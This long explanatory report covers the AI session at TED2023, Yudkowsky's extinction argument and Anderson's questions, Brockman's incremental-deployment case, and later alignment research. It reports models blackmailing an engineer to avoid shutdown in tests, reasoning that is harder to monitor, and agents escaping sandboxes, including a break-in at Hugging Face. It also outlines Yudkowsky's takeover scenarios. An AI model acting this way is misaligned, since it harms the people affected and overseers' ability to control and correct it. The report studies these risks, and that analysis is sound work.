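# The AI talks at TED2023 in Vancouver

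## What happened in the AI session at TED2023, and who heard it?

TED (Technology, Entertainment, Design) is a media nonprofit that holds conferences of short talks and puts the recordings online for free. It held its first conference in 1984. Chris Anderson took it over in 2001 and still ran it in 2023. Its main conference that year, TED2023, took place from 17 to 21 April at the Vancouver Convention Centre in Canada, under the theme "Possibility". UDLA (2023), an Ecuadorian university that screened the talks, counted 68 of them in twelve sessions. The business writer Tim Leberecht (2023), who attended, put the attendance at 1,800 in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*. In *TED, AI, and the test of time*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) called 2023 the first year in which AI was a central focus at TED.

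The reason was two releases by OpenAI, a San Francisco company, in the five months before the conference: the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a stronger model to run it, in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so OpenAI then trains the model further on human feedback. People rate its answers, and the training rewards the kinds of answer they rate well.

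The terms "alignment" and "superintelligence" also came up repeatedly in Vancouver. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem since 2001, described it more starkly in his talk as shaping a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Superintelligence means an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, which nobody had built by April 2023.

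In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human existence, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and The Decoder reported that Marcus did too. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. A pause would still have affected OpenAI first, and TED had given OpenAI's president the opening slot.

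### The six talks of Session 2

Anderson told the audience that AI was "as significant as the advent of the internet", according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, a commentary by someone who was in the hall. Six people then spoke, in an order that Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) sets out:

1. Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, demonstrated coming features of ChatGPT and defended releasing AI to the public step by step.
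2. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued that language models lack common sense and that making them bigger would not supply it.
3. Marcus warned that unreliable AI would flood the world with misinformation, and called for a global, neutral, nonprofit body to govern it.
4. Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a very late addition to the programme, argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone.
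5. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI systems, argued that the United States must put AI to military use faster than its rivals.
6. Sal Khan, founder of the free online school Khan Academy, presented an AI tutor, Khanmigo, as a way to give every student personal teaching.

The session almost certainly took place on the morning of Tuesday 18 April. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) first dates it to Tuesday but later refers to "Monday's talks". Tuesday fits the rest of the programme, since TED's *Imagining a pathway to a sustainable future* (2023) puts Session 5 on Wednesday. Later that week, Axios also misdated a Thursday talk to Wednesday.

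Wang's was the only one of the six talks about war. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, the birthplace of the atomic bomb, where both his parents worked as scientists, and he concluded from the bomb's history that the country that fits a new technology into its fighting fastest wins. Wang (2023) argued in *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race* that the United States was already behind. China led in computer vision, was following fast in large language models, and spent ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI. Wang attributed the American lag partly to data. The American armed forces own the world's largest fleet of military hardware but throw away or lock up most of the data it produces, and data from the internet is no substitute. He also said that American technology companies had come to treat government work as taboo. He cited Ukraine as evidence that AI can help the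 weaker side. Russia had over 900,000 troops and 1,300 aircraft against Ukraine's 200,000 and 130, yet drones, AI-based targeting and image analysis had helped Ukraine to hold out. Scale AI's own software had examined more than 2,000 square kilometres for battle damage, concentrating on Kyiv, Kharkiv and Dnipro, and had identified over 370,000 structures. Wang predicted that AI would be the dominant force in warfare within ten years. He also expected it to make disinformation nearly impossible to identify, and pointed to Chinese campaigns during Taiwanese elections and to a fabricated video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to order a surrender. Video Highlight's *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race* summarises his final argument, which was about deterrence. Wang argued that fear of the atomic bomb prevented nuclear war because the stakes were plain to everyone.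 With AI, a country cannot be sure how its systems compare with an adversary's, because their strength depends on the data underneath. He concluded that data becomes a kind of ammunition and that American technologists have a duty to help supply it.

Wang had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Scale AI sells well-prepared data, and the think tank CSIS, in *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, lists the US Department of Defense among the bodies the company works with. His Ukrainian example was also weaker than it sounded, because his list of decisive technologies included Javelin missiles, an anti-tank weapon much older than the AI he was describing. But his argument mattered to the session because it is the standard objection to a pause. If Wang was right about China, a pause that bound only Americans would hand over the lead. Yudkowsky had just told the same audience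 that a six-month pause would be far too little, and if he was right about the danger, winning Wang's race would be worth nothing. Wang was still making his case in January 2025, when he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America must win the AI war", as Reed Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*.

AI came up on other days too. Tom Graham spoke about deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people. His company, Metaphysic, makes the fake Tom Cruise videos on the TikTok account @DeepTomCruise. A biography that the University of Limerick (2023) distributed for its own screening describes him as a lawyer who wants people to keep control of their digital likenesses. On Thursday 20 April, Imran Chaudhri presented a wearable device, the Humane AI pin (TED, *Celebrating the unbridled power of imagination*, 2023). Most of Session 10,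 held the same day, featured people who make or curate art with AI (TED, 2023). Refik Anadol showed moving images of coral reefs generated by an algorithm trained on more than 100 million pictures of coral. K Allado-McDowell, who had written a book with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was enthusiastic about the medium but expected most of its output to be "garbage".

### How the room reacted

Axios reported that, in a show of hands, most of the audience said AI excited them and most also said it scared them, so at least some must have felt both. MediaPost's commentator described a usually pro-technology audience that was now "a little anxious", and heard nervous laughter during Anderson's questions to Brockman. Cool Hunting reported applause for Brockman and a standing ovation from "a handful" of people in a hall of 1,800.

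The next day Leberecht went to a private dinner about AI with some 150 guests. The host asked everyone who was "only concerned" to raise a hand, and only the man sitting next to Leberecht did. When the host asked who was "only excited", half the room raised their hands. Leberecht then told the man that he was now only concerned as well.

These accounts are anecdotes, each based on one writer's impression, and nobody published a count of the hands raised in the hall. The people voting had chosen to attend a conference about possibility, and they voted in full view of colleagues and potential business partners. The two polls are also hard to reconcile, because most of the hall admitted to being scared while half of the dinner guests claimed no concern at all. The wording may explain part of the gap, and so may the guest list, since a private dinner on AI probably drew more people with a stake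 in it. At most, the stories show that fear of AI was respectable at TED in April 2023 and had not replaced enthusiasm, but not what share of the audience changed its mind because of a talk.

Several attendees also complained about what the talks included or left out. Axios noted that the session paid less attention to jobs, and to the chance that AI would enrich people who were already powerful while harming those already at the margins. Thursday's artists' session also contained little discussion of what AI would do to artists' incomes, according to Axios' *When humans and machines share a canvas* (2023), although many illustrators and writers feared that employers would soon find machine-made work "good enough". The threat to jobs was already well known, and Leberecht's essay cites an estimate of 300 million jobs lost worldwide.

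Leberecht objected mainly to the enthusiasts themselves. None of the AI creators on stage seemed to him "particularly trustworthy". Their concern struck him as casual, and he suspected that their commercial incentives were part of the reason. Brockman's case for learning from public use reminded him of Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", a phrase that MediaPost's commentator also used. These criticisms are about manner and don't settle whether Brockman's policy was a good one. The investor Eze Vidra, who also attended, wrote on VC Cafe (2023) that TED had balanced the promise of AI well against its dangers. But he came away with "no real answers" to the risks beyond a sense that the industry should agree on an ethical code and help regulators set limits.

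### The audience online

TED sold online access to the whole conference, and universities such as UDLA and Limerick held screenings. The free videos reached far more people. TED released them one at a time, and the five most debated talks came out over about three months.

| Speaker | Title | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential | April 2023 | 30 min |
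| Yejin Choi | Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid | April 2023 | 16 min |
| Sal Khan | How AI could save (not destroy) education | 1 May 2023 | 15½ min |
| Gary Marcus | The urgent risks of runaway AI — and what to do about them | May 2023 | 14 min |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Will superintelligent AI end the world? | July 2023 | 10½ min |

The order of release favoured Brockman, whose demonstration went online while the conference was still news. A recording of Yudkowsky's talk was at first behind the conference website's paywall. It then appeared, apparently by accident, on the YouTube channel of a TEDx event (an independently organised local conference in a TED programme), and disappeared again before TED released its own version.

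*The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023) had 1,519,061 views on TED.com by 27 July 2024. The YouTube copy of Khan's talk, which TED (2023) posted on 1 May, had 1,818,248 views on 2 May 2025. These counts don't show which talk drew the larger audience, because they come from different platforms, nine months apart, and neither includes views on the other site. They also exclude podcast listeners, and TED released Choi's talk as a podcast episode as well. One person can account for several views, and a view need not mean that anyone watched to the end. Still, each count is more than 800 times the number of people in the hall.

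### What TED did next

On 17 October 2023, six months after Vancouver, TED held its first conference on AI, in San Francisco, with more than 30 speakers in a day. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who spoke there, described a split between those who wanted to speed AI up and those who wanted to slow it down. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, opened by arguing that AI would not wipe out humanity and was the solution to problems rather than the problem. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, expected machines to outsmart people within two or three years and then take control. Topol regretted that the two gave separate talks instead of debating each other. TED has since turned the conference into a series, held in Vienna and San Francisco.

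The main 2024 conference, by contrast, leaned toward optimism about AI. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, spoke of AI revealing "the entire tree" of knowledge, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called AI a new digital species, and the investor Vinod Khosla promised free medical advice and education for all. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) reports that these speakers only briefly acknowledged the risks. The more cautious speakers came from outside the companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for outside audits of AI developers, and the ethics specialist Rumman Chowdhury wanted people to have a right to find and repair flaws in AI systems.

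Anderson returned to the questions of 2023 on 11 April 2025, when he interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the TED stage. By then ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Anderson asked why members of OpenAI's safety team had left. Altman pointed to the company's safety record. Anderson objected that a record proves little about a technology whose power is growing exponentially, and asked whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw danger. Altman answered that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and gathering feedback "while the stakes are relatively low" (Altman and Anderson 2025). Brockman had defended OpenAI in much the same way two years earlier, but the company was now releasing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on the internet by themselves. Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with one of them, Operator, and had stopped when it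 requested his credit card. Altman called agents "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced".

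## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky argue, and how did he answer Chris Anderson?

Yudkowsky came to Vancouver as the best-known advocate of stopping AI development altogether. He had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning that became a centre of discussion about AI risk. By his own account, he more or less started the field of alignment when nobody else thought it worth the effort. He told the TED audience that he thought he had failed.

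On 29 March 2023, less than three weeks before the talk, Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed the pause letter. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but far too small for the danger. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI systems), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

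Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. In a podcast interview the next day, he said his main hope for those years was to make humans more intelligent, because he did not expect anyone to solve alignment quickly.

TED invited Yudkowsky on 14 April, the Friday before the conference. He had six minutes and no slides, and he read the text from his phone, according to Eze Vidra on VC Cafe. MediaPost paraphrased Anderson as telling the audience that he wanted "an even more urgent voice" in the discussion. The questions afterwards took almost as long as the talk.

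Press accounts often misquoted him. Cool Hunting quoted him as saying that the issue needed "gravitas", but the transcript has "seriousness". Leberecht made a more important change by quoting "We're all going to die" without the condition that came before it. Yudkowsky had said that everyone would die if humanity actually attempted the task in its present state of preparation, so humanity could survive by not attempting it. But shortly afterwards he said that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die, which means Leberecht still reported his forecast correctly.

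### The argument

The talk contains five steps:

1. Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. Developers adjust huge tables of numbers until the system performs better.
2. Companies will keep scaling these systems and will at some point produce one that is smarter than humanity. Nobody can calculate when. Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4.
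3. Training with a "thumbs up" for good results and a "thumbs down" for bad ones does not create a mind that still wants good things once it is smarter than its trainers.
4. The first AI that is smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ from all earlier ones, so methods that worked before may fail. If they do, nobody will be left to try again.
5. Humanity will therefore face something smarter than itself that wants nothing people would recognise as valuable.

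Yudkowsky compared the conflict that would follow to a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Similarly, Yudkowsky said, he could not describe how a superintelligence would defeat humanity but could still be confident that it would.

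Yudkowsky's chess analogy is a reply to people who refuse to worry until they hear a detailed scenario, but it doesn't show that humanity and the AI would start level. A strong human player with an extra queen can beat Stockfish, and humanity would start with all the factories, armies and power stations. One of the real disagreements about AI risk is how much that head start would help. In TIME, Yudkowsky had compared the AI to an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people. He expected it to leave its computers quickly, for example by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.

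### Do trained values hold in new situations?

Yudkowsky gave no argument for step 3, so the audience could not judge it. He said he lacked the time and told people to search for his "List of Lethalities", a long post he published in 2022.

Training on human feedback strengthens whatever inside the model produced an answer that people rated well. A model that cares about people and one that has only learned what raters like would both produce such answers. Raters cannot tell them apart as long as their answers match, and the difference appears only in situations that the training did not cover. Much simpler systems have the same problem. One network meant to recognise skin cancer had learned to react to rulers, because doctors often photograph suspicious moles next to one.

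Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since studied the problem directly by testing them with fictional temptations. In one test, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats. That training had been enough for models that only talked, but it did not carry over to models that could act.

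The team then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of this kind. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice also lowered the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much data.

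Yudkowsky could cite the weak effect of the first remedy as support. He could also cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on imitations of the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The advice conversations are harder to fit into his account, because what the model learned from them governed its behaviour in a very different setting.

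Other results are similarly mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on what they had read. So the same feedback is compatible with different values, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but developers have some power to choose between them. OpenAI tested a related method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, but the effects of the documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

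Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls generalisation the "fundamental challenge" of alignment.

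Two of the leading companies therefore now accept a moderate version of step 3, that good behaviour in training may not last in new situations and developers cannot be sure when it will. Step 5 is a much stronger claim, and these experiments do not establish it. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmailing models fell back on how AIs behave in science fiction. That is a bad result but hardly an alien one, and better training made it rarer. But none of the experiments involved a system smarter than its trainers in the general sense Yudkowsky meant, so they cannot show what goals such a system would have.

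### Why there may be no second try

Yudkowsky expected that people could solve alignment with unlimited time and attempts, which is how science usually proceeds. But he thought it "a large ask" to get an unprecedented engineering problem right on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt to align an AI capable of killing everyone.

The main reply is that dangerous abilities may arrive gradually, which would let developers learn from the failures of weaker systems. Brockman had defended OpenAI's public releases in the same session on similar grounds. Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example. The company found the behaviour in a fictional test, looked for the cause and largely removed it before models were capable enough for it to be catastrophic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the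 repairs. Their best methods reduced ten kinds of failure, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. In TIME, Yudkowsky had said that the plan to have AI do the alignment work should make any sensible person panic. The experiment weakens that objection for failures that a benchmark can measure, but it leaves out the harder cases, where people cannot easily tell whether the AI's solution is right.

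Gradual progress also leaves a gap that testing cannot close. A weak AI that turns against its developers will fail, while a sufficiently strong one might succeed, so tests on the weak one cannot directly show how an AI behaves when it has a real chance of winning. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls such situations "dangerous inputs". His plan begins with good behaviour on safe inputs, and the difficulty is then making that behaviour carry over to dangerous ones.

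If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the gap may be small enough to cross. But developers would need to notice trouble early, which is getting harder in some respects. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on imitations of a test can hide a problem without removing it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers rely on that reasoning to catch a model planning something it should not do. They can also look at the model's internal activity. But Lindsey's team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding that activity to work that may improve safety within 6 to 18 months, so the first step of Yudkowsky's argument has held up well.

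Many people inside the companies share part of his worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### What he proposed

Yudkowsky told the audience that he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take", a shorter version of the TIME proposal, was an international coalition that would ban large training runs, track all GPU sales and monitor all data centres. The coalition would have to be willing to risk a shooting conflict between nations to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed.

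This proposal needs more support than the rest of the talk. Yudkowsky had said that listeners did not need to believe his exact predictions to be worried, and only had to doubt that the first critical try would go well. Many people with that doubt would favour stricter testing or a slower pace. Risking war makes sense only to someone who thinks that extinction is likely and that milder measures would not prevent it.

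### Anderson's three challenges

Anderson first asked for one or two scenarios in which an AI could destroy humanity, since it would have to escape from the internet and take control of physical resources. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen might build it and still be surprised when cold air came out, because they did not know the law that relates temperature and pressure. He said a superintelligence could likewise use laws of nature that people have not discovered.

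He then suggested that an AI might be extremely persuasive, or might design a virus that gives people a cold and leaves them easier to persuade. It might also build its own artificial biology from materials with much stronger bonds than those in proteins. As evidence that nature can be improved on, he mentioned design work on artificial red blood cells. These cells would contain tiny sapphire vessels and could hold a hundred times as much oxygen as real ones.

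The air conditioner analogy shows why a correct prediction might sound absurd in advance. It is less helpful on Anderson's question about how an AI could get from the internet into the physical world. In the analogy, people in the 11th century willingly build the machine. A real AI would need laboratories, materials and probably many failed experiments, and Yudkowsky did not explain on stage how it would get them. His remark in TIME about ordering proteins by email would have been a better answer for this audience.

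Anderson then asked why an AI would want to harm people, given that it has no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that almost any goal could lead an AI to do so if some part of the goal has no limit. Humans have unlimited wishes too, he said, since people would be glad to see ever more galaxies full of happy lives. He imagined an AI that wants to keep making tiny molecular squiggles without limit. It would use more and more material, and could kill everyone as a side effect. It could also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or by using up all the chemical energy on Earth.

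This part of the argument does not require the AI to hate anyone, which was Anderson's concern, but it does depend on step 3. An AI whose unlimited wish was for people to live well would have strong reason to keep them alive. Whether training can reliably instil that wish is uncertain, so the evidence on generalisation matters here too. An AI would also have much less reason to seize resources if it had only modest goals that it could fully satisfy. Yudkowsky's answer was that one unlimited goal among many is enough to give it that reason.

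In his last question, Anderson said that some people in AI feared Yudkowsky's strong views could make him "a very destructive figure", and asked whether he saw any limits or thought that any measure was justified. The fear came from a recent Vice article, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which had accused him of asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war that his remedy might cause. Yudkowsky had replied in an addendum to the TIME article that he opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that states should bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

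On stage he answered that only states and international agreements could work. He said he had never proposed that individuals use violence, and that the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. This is weak reassurance, because it leaves open what he would think if violence did work. In the addendum he had given a better reason, distinguishing lawful force, which backs every law, from unlawful force, which damages society even when the cause is good.

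He also said that all international agreements tend to rest on force in the end, against countries that sign and countries that do not. One reader on LessWrong called this false and pointed to the many agreements on trade, climate and nuclear disarmament that countries keep because they want good relations and expect others to reciprocate. Another reader, in the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, had already objected that attacking countries outside a treaty goes well beyond giving the treaty "teeth". The critics were right, and Yudkowsky had conceded most of this before he reached Vancouver. In his addendum of 31 March, he accepted that most agreements bind only their signatories and called a threat against other countries extraordinary, citing Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He can still defend his proposal, but only as an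 exception, because a ban on something that might kill everyone could need stronger enforcement than a trade deal.

### The response

Leberecht saw astonished faces in the hall and thought Yudkowsky seemed to be grieving already. Vidra called it perhaps the most controversial talk of the conference. The audience laughs often in the recording, sometimes at deliberate jokes. When Anderson asked whether he really thought the AIs would find something more devious than his own examples, Yudkowsky asked whether Anderson doubted that they would be smarter than him, and pulled a stupid face. The audience also laughed at moments that were not funny, which several viewers heard as nervousness. Many people stood to applaud at the end.

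Some people outside the conference saw the talk before its official release, through the accidental TEDx upload. bayesed (2023) shared the upload on LessWrong on 7 May in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky said that his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" had come out early. Some viewers mistook it for a talk at a minor local event.

The upload started an argument on LessWrong about whether Yudkowsky should have given the talk. One commenter, who credited Yudkowsky with bringing him into the field, called him a poor public speaker whose manner made people look for reasons to disagree. The commenter feared that this would polarise the public, and wanted Yudkowsky to improve quickly or step aside. Another thought the lack of polish had helped, because the audience saw a scientist with a warning and no interest in status, and stood up for him. The first commenter partly conceded, agreeing that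 this talk lacked the condescension he had heard in Yudkowsky's earlier appearances.

One commenter liked the chess comparison but thought that talk of squiggles made the danger seem like a joke and that nanotechnology sounded too much like science fiction. Another thought Anderson's first question showed that the talk had assumed too much knowledge. Nearly everyone in the thread already took the risk seriously, and nobody had measured how outsiders reacted, so their guesses about those reactions are weak evidence.

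Yudkowsky made the case at book length in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. The title includes the condition, "if anyone builds it", that Leberecht's quotation left out. The book repeats his argument that training produces goals nobody chose, and his call for an international halt that states would back with force. Some critics praised its clarity even where they found the conclusion hard to accept, while others complained that it relied on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

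## What did Greg Brockman and Sal Khan promise, and what came of it?

Brockman opened the AI session and Khan closed it, and both demonstrated software running on GPT-4. Brockman promised that OpenAI could manage an unpredictable technology by releasing it in small steps. Khan promised every student on the planet a personal tutor.

### What Brockman demonstrated

Brockman showed ChatGPT with plug-ins, which let the chatbot operate other software. The blog post *跟TED演讲学英文* includes a transcript of the demonstration. He first asked for a meal to eat after the conference and a picture of it. ChatGPT devised the meal and wrote a prompt for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which made the picture. Brockman then asked for a shopping list and a tweet about the meal, without naming the tools. ChatGPT sent the ingredients to Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and drafted the tweet through Zapier,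 which links different apps. Brockman could change the quantities, and he read the tweet before approving it.

Next he asked GPT-4 how much time had passed between two blog posts about AI training. It answered two months. When he told it to check, it searched the web, opened the posts, linked to them and corrected its answer to two months and one week.

In the last demonstration, Brockman uploaded a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers from the previous 30 years and asked for some exploratory graphs. ChatGPT wrote and ran code to produce a graph of authors per paper, a graph of papers per year, and a cloud of common words in the titles. The yearly graph plunged in 2023 because the data stopped in April and ChatGPT had treated the year as complete. Brockman objected and asked what share of the 2022 papers had appeared by 13 April. If a quarter had, for example, a fair projection for 2023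 would be four times the count so far. ChatGPT then corrected the graph.

Brockman argued that people and AI can check each other's work, and that AI training depends on it. When Khan Academy first tried GPT-4, the model accepted students' wrong arithmetic. Khan gave 20 hours of feedback, and within a couple of months OpenAI had trained the model to point out such mistakes. But feedback gets harder to give as tasks get harder. Brockman compared this to a parent who inspects only the bedroom floor and may be teaching the child to stuff the toys into the closet. Similarly, nobody can judge a book summary without reading the book. He proposed having AI do the tedious part of the checking while people supervise, and using people's judgements to train the next model.

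The demonstrations also showed a limit of this plan. Brockman caught the error in the graph because he knew the year was not over, and a user who knew less about the data could have missed a subtler mistake. By 2026 OpenAI sometimes postponed the human check. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that in the last month before a design deadline for OpenAI's own chip, the team let a model keep optimising the design and studied its changes only afterwards. He defended the decision because the team could verify by other means that the design was correct. There is no such test for a book summary or a piece of advice.

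### Why not expect something terrible?

Anderson mainly challenged Brockman about emergence, the appearance of new abilities as models grow. Brockman gave two examples. An early OpenAI model trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. ChatGPT could add two 40-digit numbers, whose sum it could not have memorised, but often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one. OpenAI could predict some abilities, such as GPT-4's performance on coding problems, from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Anderson asked why, if larger models could still surprise their makers, there wasn't "a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging".

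Brockman answered by defending incremental deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing systems step by step and learning from public use. He was terrified by the alternative of building something very powerful in secret, working out how to make it safe, and then switching it on and hoping. Early release lets people see a system in action while it is still weak, and lets developers build a track record on tasks they can supervise before moving on to harder ones. He described this as letting "reality hit you in the face". OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3 mainly to spread misinformation and tip elections, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam.

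Anderson then described a box that very probably contains wonderful gifts but has a one percent chance of releasing unimaginable evils. Brockman said he would "absolutely not" open it and would rather have such a box 500 years away than five. But he did not think anyone had that choice, because computers and algorithms keep improving whether or not anyone combines them into a powerful AI. If nobody does, the unused potential builds up into what he called an overhang, and whoever finally combines them gets a very powerful system before anyone has had time to adjust.

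The overhang argument is a real reason for a careful developer not to wait, but it assumes a fixed pace of progress. A release can reduce the overhang and also speed up the race, and Anderson had already pointed out that Google and Meta were rushing to catch up because of ChatGPT. The spam story is much weaker evidence, because the most common abuse of a tool need not be the most harmful, and GPT-3's record cannot show what people would do with a stronger model.

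MediaPost and Leberecht compared this policy to Facebook's "move fast and break things". The comparison is only partly fair, because Facebook accepted damage in order to move quickly, whereas Brockman argued that small failures now would prevent a large one later. His argument depends on the early failures staying small, and Yudkowsky objected that some errors leave no chance to try again.

ChatGPT's launch shows how hard it is to judge in advance how big a step a release will be. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November, with an older model, mainly to test its infrastructure. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to try the chatbot and planned only a "low-key research preview", but the public response overwhelmed its servers.

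### How incremental deployment has worked since

The plug-ins are a good example of the policy working. Developers built thousands of them, according to Gizmodo, but Altman soon said that they lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. The programmer Simon Willison used ChatGPT's web browsing and code tools daily in 2023, but did not keep using any plug-in from an outside company. OpenAI blocked new plug-in conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April, according to a post on its user forum (*Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*). It replaced them with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, and told users that it had used their feedback in the design (KnowTechie). In 2025 it adopted an open standard for connecting AI to other software, according to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*.

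Brockman now regards all of these as part of a "connector era", in which an AI could use a program only if someone had built a link to it. He says Astra, the model OpenAI released in 2026, can operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. So the shopping demonstration foreshadowed what AI agents do today, but OpenAI had to discard the method he showed, though an unpopular plug-in does little harm.

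A more serious failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Because it happened during a test, feedback from the public could not have prevented it. Incremental deployment protects people from untested systems, but testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous.

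Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI had not checked its own sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agents, when it had been preparing for models with strong hacking skills since February. Brockman replied that earlier models would have found much less. He said OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to look for weaknesses in its own systems. OpenAI learned from the incident, as Brockman's policy predicts, but it had foreseen the danger months earlier, and its delay harmed another company's systems.

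OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) sets out the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

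OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity doesn't measure danger, and two models with the same score could behave very differently in a sandbox.

The proposal is an important change from Brockman's position in 2023, which was that OpenAI would discover many of the risks by releasing a system and watching what happened. Now a developer would have to show its safeguards first. Altman and Brockman also argue that laboratories need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, and so they concede much of what Anderson had said about the race. Brockman had told Anderson that the best approach "may shift", so the change does not contradict what he said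 in Vancouver. But the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, so the proposal does not commit anyone to stopping at any particular point.

### Khan and the two sigma problem

Khan built his talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, on a 1984 result from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student would do better than about 98% of the ordinary class. Bloom called this a problem because schools could not afford a tutor for everyone. Khan proposed that AI could be that tutor.

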